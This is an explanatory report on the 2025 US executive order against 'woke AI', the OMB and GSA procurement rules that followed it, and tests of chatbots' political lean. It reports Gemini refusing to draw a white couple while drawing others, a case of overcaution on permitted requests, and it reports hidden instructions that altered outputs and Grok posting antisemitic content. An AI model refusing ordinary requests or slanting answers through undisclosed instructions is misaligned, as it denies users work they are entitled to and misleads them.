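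The binding part of the order tells agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** LLMs must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

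Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to account for technical limitations, leave companies room to comply in different ways, and let them meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, agencies should not require companies to disclose a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which companies guard closely.

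Agencies then had to write the principles into each new LLM contract and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a company breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for decommissioning the model. The order does not specify the amount, which could be large if many of an agency's systems depend on the model.

The order applies only to federal purchasing, and it directs OMB to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, so companies can still sell any chatbot to the public. But building separate versions for the government and the public costs money, so a condition on federal contracts may also affect the public version.

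### The AI Action Plan and the NIST framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists its authors as Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan called for the government to buy only from LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and the order put this recommendation into effect.

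The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revise the voluntary framework that organisations use to manage the risks of AI "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The recommendation did not bind companies, but it extended the campaign beyond government purchasing to the advice the government gives others.

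The order also brought the dispute back to AI ethics. Researchers in that field consider a model biased if it draws only white chief executives, and they see adjustments like Google's as an attempt to fix this. Under the order's definition, such adjustments can themselves count as bias. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, a civil rights advocate at The Leadership Conference, told the Associated Press that there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that "works for all people". Gemini fits neither category neatly, because it refused to draw a white couple when Google was trying to make it work for everyone.

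### Two accounts of the same fault

Trump and Google agree that the pictures were wrong but disagree about why. According to the order, the model changed historical figures "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". That suggests that someone at Google chose diversity over accuracy, whereas Raghavan's earlier description of an oversight in the tuning suggests that nobody had weighed the two for historical scenes.

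The pictures fit Google's version better. But if colleagues warned the team before the launch, as Solana's sources said, the executive order's version becomes more plausible, because Google would have released the feature knowing that its images might be less accurate.

The order's word "trained" is also questionable. Most of the evidence suggests that the images resulted from rewritten prompts, not from the image model's training, although Google may have trained the model that rewrote the prompts. The order also doesn't mention the bias that Google was trying to correct.

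### Would the Gemini of February 2024 have passed?

If the order had been in force in February 2024, an agency buying Gemini would have had difficulty applying it to the image generator. The order's lead example is about images, but it covers LLMs, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Imagen 2, the model that produced the images, was not an LLM. The order left it to OMB to set out what agencies should consider before applying the principles to other kinds of AI.

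However, Gemini's chatbot was an LLM, and according to the best available account, an LLM also rewrote the prompts. If the principles covered that step, Gemini would probably have violated the neutrality principle. Google had told the system to vary people's ethnicity, which users had not asked for, and they could not readily see the instruction. Google might have argued that it was correcting a technical bias rather than making an ideological judgment, but the order's definition of DEI includes manipulating racial representation.

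Google might have solved that problem by publishing the instruction, since the order accepts a system prompt as a form of disclosure. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the company discloses how it guides the model. The text is less clear, because the neutrality principle also forbids manipulating responses in favour of DEI and makes no explicit exception for manipulation that the company discloses.

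The disclosure option applies only to the order's neutrality principle, and letting users read the instruction that produced a picture of a Black founder of the United States would not have made the picture historically accurate. Google could have argued that a request for a picture is not a request for "factual information or analysis", but the order separately requires LLMs to prioritise historical accuracy.

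The refusals are harder to judge under the order. Gemini would draw a Chinese couple but not a white one, which is racial discrimination, and the order counts that as DEI. But the order forbids developers only from intentionally building in ideological judgments, and Raghavan said that Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended. The same limit would matter for the text answers if Brin was right that Google had not intended them to lean left. The order is therefore best suited to deliberate, hidden instructions and much weaker against a lean that a model has picked up from its training data.

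### Objections to the order, and the replies

Many critics doubted that any company could meet the standard. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and former US science envoy for AI, considered freedom from bias impossible in practice, according to *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025). Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under Biden, argued that LLMs reflect "all the contradictions and biases in human language". Supporters could reply that the order doesn't demand perfection, since a company can control what it builds in intentionally and OMB's guidance had to allow for technical limits. That reply is a good defense of the rule for developers, but a weaker one of the sentence that LLMs "shall be neutral", which has no exception for unintended bias.

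Others objected that the order imposes a viewpoint of its own. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, called it "coerced ideological compliance". Secreto compared it to China's use of state power against views it dislikes, but called Trump's approach "softer". KTVZ reported that Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and four other companies, calling the Republican effort "dangerous and unconstitutional" even if the claims of bias were accurate.

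Chilson rejected the comparison with China, whose regulators approve models before release and make companies filter out banned content. He said Trump's order does not require or forbid particular outputs. He is right about the directives, which list no forbidden answers. But DEI is the only ideology the order names, and a company that might have to pay decommissioning costs has good reason to avoid anything the government has called "destructive".

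The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, worried that a company might respond by, for example, instructing its model to deny the effects of climate change while still sounding objective. Such a hidden instruction would itself break the neutrality principle, but the agencies enforcing that principle answer to the administration the company would be trying to please.

The choice of examples added to these suspicions. Robertson, in *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, called them politically lopsided. That is fair, since all three concern complaints that conservatives had made about race or gender. Rufo summed up the order on X by repeating them, in a post that Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* quoted with approval. Robertson also said that Google had quickly fixed Gemini's fault, which is less accurate. Google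 switched the feature off quickly but took six months to bring back pictures of people. In the order's defense, its ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" applies to conservative ones too.

Grok was the obvious test of that reply. Earlier in July it had posted antisemitic comments and praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI had hurried to remove the posts. Days later the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI and Google. Trump's order, signed the following week, did not mention Grok, but it used the term "truth-seeking," which Musk often uses to describe Grok's mission.

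*Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train* reports that the law professor Mark Lemley asked whether the government would now ban Grok, and that Chowdhury said her biggest fear was that companies would rework their training data to suit the party in power. She pointed to Musk's plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. Read literally, the two principles apply to Grok as much as to Gemini. When the Associated Press asked xAI how the order would affect Grok, a spokesperson pointed to a company comment that called Trump's AI announcements a "positive step", and did not answer a follow-up question.

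## Contract rules and tests of neutrality (August 2025 to December 2026)

Before agencies could reject a chatbot under the order, they needed guidance on what a company must show and what counts as a breach. Trump had given the budget office, OMB, until 20 November 2025 to write it. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on 11 December, as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo details what companies must show but gives agencies little help in recognising a breach.

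### What companies must disclose

An agency that wants to buy an LLM must now ask the seller for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the Unbiased AI Principles.

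An agency can ask for more information if it needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot. This can include system prompts, content filters, the results of the company's own bias tests, and details of any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

The instructions that probably caused Gemini's pictures fall on the optional list. An agency buying the 2024 version of Gemini could have collected all four required items without learning that Google had told the system to vary people's ethnicity. Vought also partly answered whether the rules cover image generators. Agencies must decide whether to apply the requirements to them and, where practicable, use the memo as a guide to what documents to request.

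Agencies had to put the contract terms into new solicitations immediately and, where feasible, into existing contracts before extending them. By 11 March 2026 they also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Vought told agencies to make the disclosure terms a condition of payment, so that they could end a contract if a company refused to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though he encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

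Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which had made the order's target explicit. He also set no test or pass mark. The one method he mentioned, comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics, was only an example of what companies might do themselves. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, since a company can choose both the questions and the scoring. But an official test would give the government more power to decide which answers are neutral.

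Agencies applied the memo at different speeds. The Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05* (2026), a letter on applying M-26-04 to the department's contracts, is dated 8 May, two months after the deadline for updating policies.

### The first draft of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other agencies buy through, so the wording of those contracts can affect companies that sell across the government. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, that required much more than disclosure.

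GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered all kinds of AI systems, not only LLMs. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. GSA left out the order's exception for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. Read literally, the draft could have caused trouble for a contractor whose chatbot wrote a partisan speech on request.

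GSA also gave the government the right to test a system at any time with its own questions and to keep the questions and methods secret. The tests could check for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", a term the draft did not define. If an agency ended a contract because the company violated the principles, the company would have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit.

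Another provision would have barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies". The ban could have covered Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple, but also restrictions unrelated to race or party politics.

The administration and the AI company Anthropic were already in a dispute over such restrictions. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", while the company wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Shortly before GSA published its draft, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Trump called the company "woke", a word that his own order had tied to DEI but that here referred to limits on military use.

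### Objections and the June draft

Contractors' first objection was that the March draft covered too much. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, warned that the draft could apply to AI features in ordinary office software. The coalition proposed limiting the clause to contracts in which AI is the product being sold.

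GSA published a second draft on 17 June, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as much narrower. The draft applied only to LLMs that process government data, and it exempted those built into common products such as word processors. GSA removed the reference to DEI and the right to use a system for any lawful purpose. A company would have to pay decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a violation after written notice, and GSA capped the amount. The government would also have to explain the basis for its finding.

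The new draft was stricter on the principles, however. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts.

That was a problem for companies that sell access to models they did not build. The coalition told GSA that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its software platform, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia said the draft would put duties on publishers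 of freely downloadable models who never see government data, and so would shut their models out of federal contracts.

Four civil-liberties and technology policy groups objected to the principles themselves. According to EPIC (2026), one of the four, they told GSA that terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" were meaningless as contract requirements without an explanation of how to measure them. They also warned that an administration could use its own tests to press companies into changing their models. They wanted GSA to keep the privacy and security rules and delete the principles.

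The companies and the campaigners had different interests, but both objected to a contract that required a result nobody had defined. Their objection was stronger against the neutrality principle than against the accuracy principle. An agency can check a chatbot's answer about who signed the Declaration of Independence against historical records, but it has no comparable record for judging whether an answer about taxes is fair.

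### The final clause

GSA released the final text at the end of September. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing policy that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final text dropped the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles.

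Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure an LLM to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Both the order and the March draft had included "historical accuracy", but GSA dropped the word "historical", the part of the standard closest to the complaint about Gemini's images of founders and popes.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
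|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | AI systems of all kinds | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM products the government buys and supplies with data |
| **Effort required** | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Must "ensure" both principles | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| **Neutrality** | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | Requirement removed |
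| **Government tests** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| **Suspension** | Until the company fixes the problem | Until the company fixes the problem | At any time |
| **Decommissioning costs** | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Although other changes helped contractors, the government can now suspend a model at any time. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA has deleted the list of those principles. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers more biased or less truthful.

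Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah". She said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the four groups, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could declare a subject ideological and refuse to work with a company over it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the four, thought a politically minded official could still pressure a company, but would have fewer opportunities to do so than under the drafts.

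GSA cannot repeal the order, however. Agencies that buy through its contracts must still follow both principles and M-26-04, so an agency's own terms may still include the neutrality requirement that GSA removed from the shared clause. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide contract programme on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

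GSA's softer clause took effect on 19 October, but the next day the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders in a memo that following the order and M-26-04 was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo. Staff use the first to choose which disclosures a purchase needs, the second to tell sellers what to submit, and the third to write the principles into the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have ended a contract over a violation of the principles.

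### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested whether chatbots were politically neutral. Its reporter Kevin Schaul asked six models questions designed by researchers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, in language suited to a 14- or 15-year-old. The Post recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

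The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Google's chatbot, whose predecessor had given conservatives their best-known example of "woke AI", was by far the most balanced, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory.

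Arya came from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's "conservative principles", yet it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. The Decoder suggested that Grok had learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers. On trans rights, Grok took only the right-leaning side, which matched Musk's public position. This could mean that Grok was deliberately adjusted, though one topic is weak evidence.

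Arya's result suggests that much of the lean is unintended, since a company that set out to sell a conservative chatbot failed to remove it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### What happened when the instructions changed

A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed its restrictions in stages. With the original instructions, the results were close to the Post's. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments then fell at each stage:

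| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word answer has little room for two arguments. The other instructions also seemed to matter, including one not to give "the essay" a title, perhaps because the word "essay" leads models to argue for one side. That explanation is tentative because the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

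The last stage kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquering territory, to which most Republicans would also answer no, so a chatbot's opposition to conquest is poor evidence of left-wing bias. But removing such questions changes what the test measures, so only the figures from before that stage compare answers to the same set of questions. In those figures, GPT-5.5 still gave one-sided left-leaning answers about a third of the time.

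The critic then used a stricter score, which measured whether an answer that mentioned both sides still favored one. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed some leftward preference, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's leanings were mild, and a separate rating of overall position placed only 10.5% of its answers solidly on the left. All of Claude's answers gave right-leaning views serious consideration.

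One AI model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots were being tested, scored these answers. The critic checked samples by hand and found close agreement. The critic also feared that the Post's figures would help Trump press AI companies to slant their products in his favour. This political concern is a reason to check the critic's work, and the critic published the code and data so that others could.

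Readers of the replication questioned whether counting arguments could measure neutrality at all, since a model could mention both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy whenever it was asked to decide. One reader proposed testing whether a model follows evidence and logic equally well to left-wing and right-wing conclusions. Another asked whether a model that always took the exact centre position would be neutral or just biased towards centrism.

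Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. The Decoder noted that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test contradict the scientific consensus, so a chatbot that gave them equal weight would have to play down facts. The order requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

### The companies' own measures

OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own tests before the Post did. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others with a strong political slant. The test checked for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any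 political bias. The estimate is low partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts requesting the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an argument for each party's health policy. A model scored well if it helped equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

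These scores are for earlier models than the ones the Post tested, and the two tests measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when someone asks for its answer in 30 words. Both companies also chose their own questions and used their own AI models to grade the answers. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, as saying that companies should make their value systems clear, "so that when we are using them we know what we are using".

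If GSA uses its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", it will have to make the same choices about how long answers may be, which questions are real disputes, and whether a chatbot passes if it gives both sides but prefers one. If GSA kept those choices secret, as its March draft would have allowed, a company with a bad score could not tell whether the problem was its model or the test.
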